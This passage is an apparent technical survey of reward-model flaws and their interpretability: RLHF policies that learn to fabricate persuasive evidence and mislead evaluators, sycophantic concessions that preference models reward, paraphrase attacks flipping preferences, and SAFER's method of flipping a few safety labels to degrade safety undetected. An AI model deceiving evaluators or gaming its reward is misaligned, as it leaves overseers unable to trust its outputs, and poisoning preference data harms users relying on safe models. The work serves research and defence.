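
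| Source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy tests (programming) | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The acceptance rates cover only the problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of mistakes can't explain the rise. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

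The policy fabricated evidence both before and after training. The fabrications were more persuasive after training, whereas earlier ones were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the chosen option. In one case, the policy supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. These policies became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. But the team did not report whether their reward models scored fabricated evidence above honest argument, or how often the policy fabricated evidence before and after training. Their result is consistent with the incentive found in Skywork's model but doesn't show that the same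 incentive was the cause.

The experiment strengthens the case for examining reward models early, because developers who spot-check a policy's answers can be persuaded in the same way as the evaluators. Probing the policy's activations didn't help much either. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

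### Rewriting twice

Every figure from the Skywork search depends on the rewriters changing one property and nothing else, but language models often make other changes too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes almost every time it rewrites a text, whatever the instruction. Comparing the rewrite with the original then also measures the effect of the corrected spelling.

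Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time. Take an answer $y$ that lacks the property. Let $y^{+}$ be the version rewritten to have it, and $y^{+-}$ the version of $y^{+}$ rewritten again to remove it. The usual estimate is $r(y^{+}) - r(y)$, and RATE uses

$$r(y^{+}) - r(y^{+-}).$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling, and spelling no longer contributes to the difference between them. The order is reversed for an answer that already has the property.

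The team tested this on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests that the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. But when that version was rewritten to start with a vowel again, it still scored −5.6. As the researchers added more spelling mistakes, the single-rewrite estimate for the whole set moved further from zero, while RATE stayed close to it.

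On several top reward models from RewardBench, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. But RATE's proof assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the property being studied, and that they add to the score without interacting with that property. If a rewriter tends to lengthen an answer when inserting an invented detail and shorten it when removing one, the effect of length won't cancel.

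The Skywork search compared each rewrite with the untouched original, the same method that failed on the film reviews. As a safeguard it used three rewriters, which helps when one of them misreads an instruction. For example, when the rewriters were asked to lengthen the bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos, one raised the average score by 6.37 points and another by 0.27, and this candidate bias failed the significance test. Using several rewriters doesn't protect against a habit they share, such as correcting spelling.

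As a quality check, GPT-5 mini rated the rewrites on whether they changed only what was necessary. It gave nearly all of them 9 or 10 out of 10, but it had written a third of them itself, so the check was not independent. In a better check, a language model guessed the property from a pair of texts, and about 93% of its guesses were essentially right. Even so, when two rewriters added the same property to the same answer, the resulting changes in score had a correlation of only about 0.5.

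Several of the ten biases have a further problem because the original answer is sometimes a single curt sentence. In one pair, the whole original answer is "I can't help with that", and the edited version adds a suggestion that a distressed user talk to a professional. Almost any polite addition might raise that answer's score. A fairer comparison would add a different sentence of the same length, but RATE would not supply one because its second rewrite only removes the added sentence. Triple spaces are the easiest finding to check, since a one-line program can insert them without changing any words.

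### One model as the judge

The search can find only flaws that its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognises as flaws. If the judge also favours a bad habit, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards the candidate. Adding a sentence on "what would change my view" to political answers raised the score by 1.71 to 3.08 points, one of the largest effects among the finalists. This change is not in the list of ten because the judge's preference for it ranged from 33% to 59% depending on the rewriter. The judge's split verdict doesn't settle whether readers would see the sentence as a welcome sign of open-mindedness or an empty formula.

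The opposite mistake is also possible. The judge disliked pointing a distressed user towards professional help and explaining a technical term in brackets, so both count as biases on the definition used here, though many people would see nothing wrong with either. Comparing the reward model's choices with people's, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does, would be more reliable, and asking people about ten finalists would take far fewer labels than asking about every candidate in the search.

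These errors become more serious once developers act on the list. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a model that describes what drives a reward model's choices, and filters the descriptions for properties that appear unrelated to an answer's quality. It then inserts each one into rejected answers and fine-tunes the reward model to keep scoring those answers below the chosen ones. If the filter wrongly includes a property that people value, this training would teach the reward model to give it less weight.

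## Sparse autoencoders trained on a preference model

The search of Skywork's reward model found biases by editing answers and recording the scores, but it did not explain the odd effect of triple spaces. Explaining a score requires knowing which properties of a text the network represents and how each one affects the score. Researchers' main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks activations down into features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space that ideally corresponds to one recognisable property of the text.

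### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, one of the numbers in the list of activations, often responds to several unrelated properties because the network represents more properties than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose two neurons represent three properties using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron changes when any one of the three properties is present, so its value alone is ambiguous. The two values together identify the property as long as only one is present at a time.

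Real texts roughly meet this condition, since any one answer has only a few of the properties it could have. An SAE relies on this. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $f$, and its decoder uses that list to rebuild an approximation of $h$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, which is its entry in the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise

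$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, so training pushes the SAE to use few of them. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. Researchers don't specify which properties the SAE should find. After training, a person or a language model labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

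### A feature's contribution to the score

With $e = h - \hat h$ for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, the score $r = w \cdot h + b$ becomes

$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) \;+\; w \cdot e \;+\; (w \cdot b_d + b).$$

The last bracket is the same for every answer. Each feature's direct contribution is $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$, its strength $f_i$ times how far its direction $d_i$ points along the reward direction $w$.

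Take the activations (2, −1, 0.5) and weights (0.5, 1, 2) from the first section's example, which gave a score of 1. Suppose an SAE with $b_d = 0$ finds two active features:

| | Direction $d_i$ | Strength $f_i$ | $w \cdot d_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 2.2 | −0.2 | −0.44 |
| Feature 2 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.4 | 1.1 | +0.44 |
| Error $e$ | (0, 0, 0.5) | | | +1.00 |

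Feature 2 is much weaker than feature 1 but contributes just as much to the score, because it lies closer to the reward direction. The two contributions cancel, so the whole score comes from the reconstruction error. The reconstruction is still good by the usual measure, since it captures about 95% of the squared length of $h$. An SAE learns to reproduce activations, and a part of an activation that is small by this measure can still strongly affect the score.

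The formula is exact, error included, only for the activations that $w$ multiplies, those at the last token after the final layer. A feature in an earlier layer also affects the score through everything that later layers compute from it, and a feature on an earlier token can reach the score only through attention. The direct test is ablation, which means subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations, running the rest of the network and recording the change in score. Doing this for every feature is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect first by attribution patching:

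$$\text{contribution of feature } i \approx f_i\,(g \cdot d_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that layer's activations. One pass forwards and one backwards through the network give this estimate for every feature at once. At the final activations $g$ equals $w$, and the estimate matches the direct contribution. Elsewhere it assumes that later layers respond in a straight line. If either of two features is enough to trigger a penalty, for example, removing one of them changes nothing.

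### "Thank you. No problem!"

In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied SAEs to an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters, built on the language model GPT-J and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons. Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six of the model's layers.

To find features that matter, the researchers scored the roughly 155,000 pairs in the dataset and kept the 2,000 with the largest gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. They then used attribution patching to pick out the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, and ablated these one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the computation needed to ablate every feature. Finally, they wrote short answers, some that should activate a feature and some that should not, and checked whether the scores changed as expected.

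| Text that activates the feature | Effect on score | What happened when they removed features |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lower | One answer's score rose from 4.79 to 6.02 |
| Repeated text | Lower | Removing two related features closed most of the gap |
| Web addresses | Lower | A gap remained even after removing five features |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Higher | Removing four features lowered the score, but usually not to that of the plain answer |
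| "You're right. I'm wrong." | Higher | Removing three features lowered the score but explained only part of the gain |

In a test where the intended answer was "I don't know", the preference model scored that answer below the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and below a "yo mama" joke. It also scored invented web addresses below an unrelated fact about Paris.

The researchers used the features that raised the score to write bad answers that score well. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris" raised its score, although the addition was irrelevant to the question. Conceding a mistake that nobody had pointed out raised the score even more, and it also raised the score on three other questions, about *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets. Claude 1.3 similarly tended to concede mistakes when users questioned its answers.

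Ablation had only partial effects, so a single feature may not be the full explanation. Several features often respond to parts of the same thing. Web addresses, for example, had separate features for "https", the slashes and ".com". The second feature for repeated text responded to the punctuation after a repetition, and it was easy to miss because its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the first. Features for famous names and film titles seemed to affect the score, but Riggs couldn't use them to write a high-scoring answer.

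The SAEs were also worse in later layers, where the features were harder to interpret and the reconstruction error was larger. This is unfortunate because the simple formula for a feature's contribution is most accurate near the end of the network. Riggs and Brinkmann suggest that activations there may not be a sparse sum of features, especially in a reward model.

### Are the features superficial?

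Readers of the post objected that the features looked shallow. One pointed out that a language model has learned many useful web addresses, so penalising all of them poorly reflects what people want. The same reader asked whether preference learning is this crude, or whether SAEs detect only simple features and miss subtler computations that correct for them. Riggs replied that this preference model was probably "just very dumb", and that he would be very surprised to find the same faults in ChatGPT's. He also blamed the dataset and the model's weak separation of chosen and rejected answers.

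Another commenter counted phrases in the training comparisons. "https://" appeared only in the preferred answer in 199 pairs and only in the rejected answer in 940. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230. Both penalties therefore have a basis in the data. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a preference model that matched these frequencies would subtract about 1.6 points for a web address and 0.3 for "I don't know". Removing the "I don't know" feature changed one answer's score by 1.2 points. That suggests the model learned a stronger penalty than these counts would produce, though the researchers had picked this answer from those with the largest effects.

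The same commenter suspected that the odd test answers show how the model fails on unfamiliar text, and that its scores for ordinary answers may be more sensible. Riggs agreed that this probably explains "Thank you. No problem!", since he believed the assistant in the training data never said both lines. As with triple spaces, a policy might never produce the phrase, and Riggs and Brinkmann did not train one to check. They also noted that the post said little about the many features that looked desirable, such as those for correct grammar and staying on topic.

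The SAE may not have been necessary, since people at AI companies already read high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing. Riggs argued that features help with the editing test. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete a full stop that the model rewards, and the active features would show this. This is a sensible way to address the problem of rewriters that change more than one property, but nobody compared the two methods directly.

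### Safety features and flipped labels

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, found a more measurable use for features, which was to identify the comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. For each feature they added up its strength over all chosen answers, $h_i^+$, and all rejected ones, $h_i^-$, and computed

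$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}.$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme values. A positive $s_i$ means the feature is more active in chosen answers. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32 with the top rating.

The researchers used these 32 features to score each comparison for safety. The score was higher the more the chosen answer activated the "safe" features, and the less it activated the "unsafe" ones, relative to the rejected answer. They then swapped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons and trained new reward models on the altered data. For contrast, they also swapped the labels of random comparisons and of those with the largest gaps in reward. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the smaller model, which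 scored 92.3% on safety and 89.4% on chat without swaps.

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 0.5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Largest reward gap | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| SAE features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 labels, chosen using the autoencoder's features, lowered the model's safety accuracy by nine points and barely changed its chat accuracy. When GPT-4o-mini ranked the pairs instead, swapping 5% of the labels left safety accuracy at 91.9% and lowered chat accuracy to 76.8%, so the features made it possible to target safety in a way that asking a language model did not. Anyone who can alter a small part of a preference dataset could use this method to do damage that would not show up on a general benchmark.

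The method is less impressive when used to improve safety. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing comparisons at random left the smaller model with an accuracy between 91.2% and 93.0%, depending on how many were removed, so noise could account for much of the gain.

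Swapping labels shows that the features identify influential training data, but not that the score depends on them. To test this, Shi and colleagues multiplied one feature, associated with refusing to cause harm, by five. The scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 in 20 ordinary ones. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the score, but the test covered only one feature and 40 comparisons.

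The labels need more caution than the numbers do. GPT-4o's ratings of safety relevance matched people's exactly for over 80% of 500 features, but those ratings don't show whether a feature is safe or unsafe. The feature with the highest contrast, number 1472, is labelled as being about content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet it counts as "safe" because it is more active in chosen answers. It may respond to refusals that mention the harmful subject. Conversely, feature 11702 is on the list of unsafe features, but its description is about avoiding harm and promoting respect. The team took each feature's sign from the data, so these mismatches did not affect the label swaps. A developer who relied on the labels to decide which features to suppress could easily make the reward model worse.

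### An autoencoder inside the reward model

In these studies the SAE is an observer, and its reconstruction error is a part of the score that nobody can read. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed that remainder by making the score depend on the features alone. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, threw away all later layers, and attached one adjustable weight to each feature:

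$$r = \sum_i f_i\, w_i.$$

They then trained the weights and the remaining language-model layers on Skywork's comparisons, keeping the SAE's encoder frozen. The resulting model, SARM, has no decoder or error term. In the version made from the 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of about 65,000 features are active at once, so each score is an exact sum of at most 192 terms.

This didn't make the reward model less accurate. The version with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork model nearly twice the size. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, which suggests that the learned features helped.

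A developer can also change what SARM rewards by editing a weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while those for other answers hardly changed. Their main experiments did not test whether a policy trained on the edited score would behave more safely.

The sum is exact, but its terms have imprecise labels. GPT-4o labelled one feature with a positive weight "ethical considerations". The texts that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." What looks like a reward for ethics may therefore be partly a reward for a polite ending. A negatively weighted feature for "derogatory and offensive" content also responds to advice on living frugally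 under an alias. Many other features had no label because they were rarely or never active in the texts the team examined.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used an SAE in *SparseRM* mainly to make a reward model cheaper to train. They left the language model unchanged and picked 128 features that were more common in good answers and 128 that were more common in bad ones. They then trained a small network to turn an answer's activations along those 256 feature directions into a score. This method needed about 1,000 labelled comparisons per task and less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters. On truthfulness, it was more accurate than the four other kinds of reward model they trained on the same data. But the small network has a hidden layer, so the score is no longer a simple sum, and a developer can't read a feature's contribution from a single weight.

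### Preferences that flip under paraphrase

If a reward model relies on superficial features, rewording an answer without changing its meaning could reverse the model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for such reversals in four reward models, including the Skywork model from the automated bias search. The researchers started with pairs of answers that a model ranked correctly. They used gradients to find the words in each answer that affected the score most, had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms or similar phrases, and repeated this until the preference flipped. In a second test, they added a warning such as "This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better answer and a line of praise to the worse one.

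They then trained an SAE on each reward model's activations, and a small classifier to tell the altered pairs from the originals. They also tried to repair the flipped preferences by suppressing the features that the alterations had made unusually active and, separately, by learning a correction to the score from all the features. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the Skywork model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons.

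| | Paraphrase | Added phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs detected from raw activations | 50.9 | 68.9 |
| Altered pairs detected from SAE features | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Flipped pairs repaired by suppressing features | 29.5 | 25.2 |
| Flipped pairs repaired by a learned correction | 20.5 | 81.3 |
| Original pairs still right after suppression | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| Original pairs still right after correction | 93.8 | 96.1 |

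The detection figures are overall classification accuracies, so the 50.9% for the raw activations is close to guessing. The 94.6% for the SAE features doesn't mean that they contained information the activations lacked, since the SAE computes them from those activations. The team averaged over all the tokens in an answer before classifying, which probably destroyed more of the signal in the raw activations than in the SAE features. The classifier may also have learned to recognise GPT-4o's rewriting, because its task was to distinguish flipped paraphrases from untouched originals. Paraphrases that left the preference intact would be a better control.

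Detecting a paraphrase was much easier than undoing its effect. Both repairs restored less than a third of the flipped preferences and introduced errors on pairs that had been right. The learned correction did better on a dataset of factual questions, where it repaired 51.7% of paraphrases and kept every original pair correct. Suppression also lowered the Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 87.0% to 81.4%, and that of a smaller Skywork model from 83.0% to 59.6%. Reconstruction error may account for some of this drop, because suppression replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction before editing them, so every answer's activations lose whatever the SAE failed to capture.

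The test also doesn't measure how often preferences flip in practice, because the researchers kept rewriting until they found a failure. The added phrases may not be neutral either, since a person might reasonably think less of an answer that ends with a warning that it may be misleading.

### Reading the comparisons themselves

Researchers can also use an SAE to analyse preference data without a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf text-embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, then subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. They trained a small SAE on these differences, with 32 features, of which about four were active for each pair. A language model described each feature from five examples. A second one then applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the team kept the feature only if the results correlated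 significantly with how strongly it activated on those pairs. This check guards against the kind of mislabelling found in *SAFER*, though a statistically significant correlation can still be weak.

Finally, a regression estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The team did this for seven datasets, after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results, in percentage points:

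| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
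| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The first row supports what Riggs and Brinkmann found inside a model trained on the same comparisons. An answer that expresses uncertainty wins 14 points less often than the answer it is compared with, so it wins about 43% of the time, close to the 42% implied by the count of "I don't know". The rows on refusals and illegal requests show why mixing datasets can be risky. Anthropic's raters preferred answers that turned down harmful requests, while LMArena's users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful LMArena examples, safety performance on RewardBench 2 improved by 37% without reducing overall performance.

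On average, these few features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could come from subtler preferences or from properties that the embeddings don't capture. The effects are also only correlations.

Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. A dataset can measure a preference for a feature only if the two answers in a pair differ in that feature. The raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, which took its answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately varied answers, they differed in content, such as whether they gave practical steps or advice about mindset.

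Every dictionary in this section has a version of this problem. Shi's team looked for features in safety data, and Riggs and Brinkmann looked only at the pairs with the largest score gaps, where a small but common incentive would be hard to see. If no pair compares a secular answer with a religious one, the data can't show which kind people prefer. A reward model trained on that data will still score secular and religious answers differently, perhaps because of its base model, and a policy can learn from that difference.

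## Tracing the score through the layers of Skywork and ArmoRM

Researchers have to train a sparse autoencoder and label its features before they can use it to explain a score. They can skip both steps by dividing the score among the network's attention and MLP blocks, since each block adds its output to a running total that the reward direction turns into a score. Nadaf used the library reward-lens to follow this total through two open reward models with 8 billion parameters each. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 computes a single score, while ArmoRM combines 19 named scores. The single-author preprint covers activations on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, and Nadaf did not train a policy against either model's score.

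### The depth at which a preference appears

The library's simplest tool, the reward lens, applies the reward direction to the running total after every layer, as if the network stopped there:

$$r^{(\ell)} = w \cdot h^{(\ell)} + b,$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the total at the last token after layer ℓ. Subtracting the result for the worse answer from the result for the better one gives the better answer's lead at that layer. Nadaf recorded the depth at which the lead first reached half its final value. If an answer finishes 6 points ahead and its lead first passes 3 points after the 30th of 32 layers, the depth is about 0.94.

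The table shows the average depth for each kind of pair, with the standard deviation across pairs, and the average size of ArmoRM's final lead.

| Pairs that test | Skywork, depth | ArmoRM, depth | ArmoRM, final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |

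In Skywork, the preference appears at about the 29th layer, whatever the pair tests. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, which could make the last layers look more important than they are. But Nadaf reports that applying the network's final normalisation step at every layer hardly changes the depths at which preferences appear.

Skywork may compute its preference earlier than the lens shows. The lens detects a preference only once the network has written it along $w$, which training fitted to the final activations. An earlier layer could already represent the preference in another direction, with later layers only moving it onto $w$. For language models, the tuned lens addresses this problem by fitting a separate translation for each layer. A linear probe at each layer would also help. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) found a much earlier location using a different method, a regression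 that linked reward to the activations of just one middle layer out of 16. However, that paper measured reward by a language model's log-probabilities and used one pair of models.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its 19 objectives, but they could also result from how Nadaf measured the score. ArmoRM's actual score is a weighted sum of the objectives, and a small gating network sets the weights for each prompt. Because this leaves no single reward direction, Nadaf used the plain average of the 19 directions. Suppose one answer leads another by 1 point on one objective and trails by 1 on a second, and the gate gives these objectives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The answer leads by 0.8 in ArmoRM's score, but the plain average shows no lead. The lens is then tracing a quantity that ArmoRM doesn't use to choose between answers.

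When the averaged lead is close to zero at the end, its depth is mostly noise. With a final lead of 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 in an early layer counts as halfway. The table fits this well, since ArmoRM's depths fall in exactly the same order as its final leads. Skywork's depths don't follow the order of its final leads, which range from 4.5 to 9.4 points. Repeating the analysis with the gate's actual weights for each prompt would show how much of the difference between the models is real.

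### Contribution and cause

Each block contributes directly to both answers' scores, and the difference between its two contributions, summed over all the blocks, is the lead. Nadaf ranked the blocks by the size of these contributions. For both models, the last layer's MLP was in the top ten for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every group. Skywork's top ten was nearly the same for all four kinds of pair, while ArmoRM's varied more.

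Ranking blocks this way takes about ten seconds per pair. Activation patching, which tests a block's causal effect on the score, takes about half an hour. The library runs the worse answer through the network and saves the output of one block. It then runs the better answer, replaces that block's output with the saved one, and records the change in score. It does this for each of the 64 blocks, two per layer. If the better answer loses its lead after the swap, the lead depended on that block.

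The compute required probably explains why Nadaf patched only one pair of each kind. Each figure in the table is the rank correlation, for a single pair of answers, between the size of a block's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Pair from | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

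These numbers are not close to 1, so a component's contribution is not a good guide to its causal effect. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most, with 5.6 points from the final one, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first two layers had the largest effects.

A toy network with three blocks shows how this can happen. Block E, the earliest, detects that an answer is correct and records this in a direction at right angles to $w$, so its own contribution is zero. Block A reads the record and adds 2 points. Block B, the last, also reads the record, but it adds 2 points only if A hasn't already.

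| Block | Contribution to the score | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | −2 |
| A | +2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |

Removing A doesn't change the score because B then supplies the 2 points. Removing E deprives both A and B of their input, so the score drops to zero. The rank correlation between the two columns, ignoring signs, is −0.5. A developer who relied on contributions would try to fix this network at A, which would have no effect.

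Nadaf explains the real results in the same way, saying that late blocks have parallel paths that can compensate for them and early blocks do not. But the paper doesn't test for compensation, and compensation can't explain the result for the final MLP. Only a normalisation step and the reward direction come after that MLP, so no later block can compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output should change the score by roughly the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two answers.

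The more likely cause is the length of the answers. The score depends only on the last token, and the library swaps activations position by position up to the end of the shorter text. If the better answer is longer, its last token keeps its original activations. Patching the final MLP then has no effect, because no later layer moves information between tokens. If the better answer is shorter, its last token receives activations from whichever token is at that position in the longer one. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the patched pairs.

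Swapping activations by position could also exaggerate the effect of the early blocks. The first MLP mostly processes individual words, and the swap gives many words in one answer the output computed for different words in the other. In the Skywork helpfulness pair, this changed the score by 30.3 points, while the average lead on helpfulness pairs was 6.4. With an effect that large, the swap seems more likely to have scrambled the answer than to have removed the reason for the preference. The library can flag patched activations that lie far from normal ones, but the reported correlations come from the version without this check.

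So the correlations are weak evidence about how far contribution and cause differ in these two models. The toy network shows that a contribution need not be a cause, so the warning holds without them. On the library's download page, Nadaf tells users to check important claims with patching. Nadaf also describes the correlations there as never positive, although two of the six are. A better experiment would use many pairs of equal length that differ in one word, such as "4" and "5" in an answer to a sum, so that every swap puts a word's activations at the matching position.

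### Confidence and hedging

Nadaf also measured how closely the reward direction matches six properties of an answer. For each property, the library takes pairs of texts with and without it, averages the difference in their final activations, and scales the result to a vector $v$ of length 1. It reports the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $w$. As a causal test, it then adds $v$ to an answer's activations in different amounts and measures how fast the score rises. These are the results for Skywork, with the ratio between the two measures added:

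| Property | Cosine with $w$ | Slope of the score | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.9 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.9 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.9 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.9 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.9 |

The nearly constant ratio is a sign that the slope is not a separate piece of evidence. By default the library adds $v$ at the final layer, where the score is just $w \cdot h + b$. Adding an amount α of $v$ therefore changes the score by

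$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot v) = \alpha\,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the slope has to be the cosine times the length of $w$, and the graph has to be a straight line. Nadaf treats the straight lines as strong evidence that the model represents these properties as directions, but any vector would produce one here, even a random one. Adding $v$ at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the rest of the network could then respond in its own way.

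In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.34 is far from chance. But confidence and hedging are close to opposites, and their vectors have about the same cosine with the reward direction. The vectors probably share something else, such as the difference between a full, well-written answer and a poor one. In a related test, Nadaf computed directions for four qualities of an answer, and in Skywork these had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another. Removing the shared part before comparing each vector with $w$ might give a more useful measure.

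The library also scores pairs of texts written to differ in one property, and for Skywork these bias probes contradict the cosines. The model scored long answers, confident answers and flattering agreement lower than their counterparts, although its cosines for verbosity, confidence and agreement are all positive. Nadaf suggests that Skywork rewards agreement on substance and penalises flattery, which would reconcile the results on agreement. That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and it doesn't explain the contradictions on length and confidence.

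There are too few probes to be conclusive, with three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so with two pairs it can be very large just because the changes were similar. Changes of −2.0 and −2.4 points give a d of about −8. With one pair the standard deviation is zero and d is infinite, which Nadaf reports for repetition and labels an artefact. ArmoRM appeared to reward confidence and formatting while Skywork penalised them, and both appeared to penalise sycophancy, but these findings need a larger test. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per property.

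### ArmoRM's 19 named objectives

Labelling features after training is error-prone, as the mislabelled safety features in *SAFER* showed. ArmoRM's developers instead chose the labels before training. The model's last layer has 19 weight vectors, each trained to predict a named rating such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity, and the gating network combines the 19 predicted ratings into the final score. A developer can see which ratings raised an answer's score, provided that each one measures the quality it is named after.

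An unreviewed audit posted on a forum in 2026 compared each of the 19 scores with people's choices between answers. A score passed if it was higher for the preferred answer in at least 65% of comparisons and the effect was statistically significant. One score passed on 800 of Anthropic's public comparisons, 17 passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset.

A label can be right even if its objective fails this test, because an objective can measure verbosity perfectly and still fail to predict people's choices if they chose for other reasons. The verbosity score picked the human choice in only 39% of Anthropic's comparisons, which could mean that raters often preferred the shorter answer. The audit's best evidence comes from HelpSteer2, where people rated each answer separately on five properties. Among pairs that differed clearly in verbosity and little in anything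 else, the verbosity score picked the more verbose answer 95% of the time. Among pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the more helpful answer only 67% of the time.

The sampling may also explain the poor result on Anthropic's data. The dataset combines comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful answer with others in which they chose the less harmful one, and the audit took the first 800 in the file, not a random sample. ArmoRM's helpfulness score agreed with the raters only 43% of the time. If most of the 800 were harmlessness comparisons, a working helpfulness score should agree with the raters at roughly this rate, since the less harmful answer is often a refusal.

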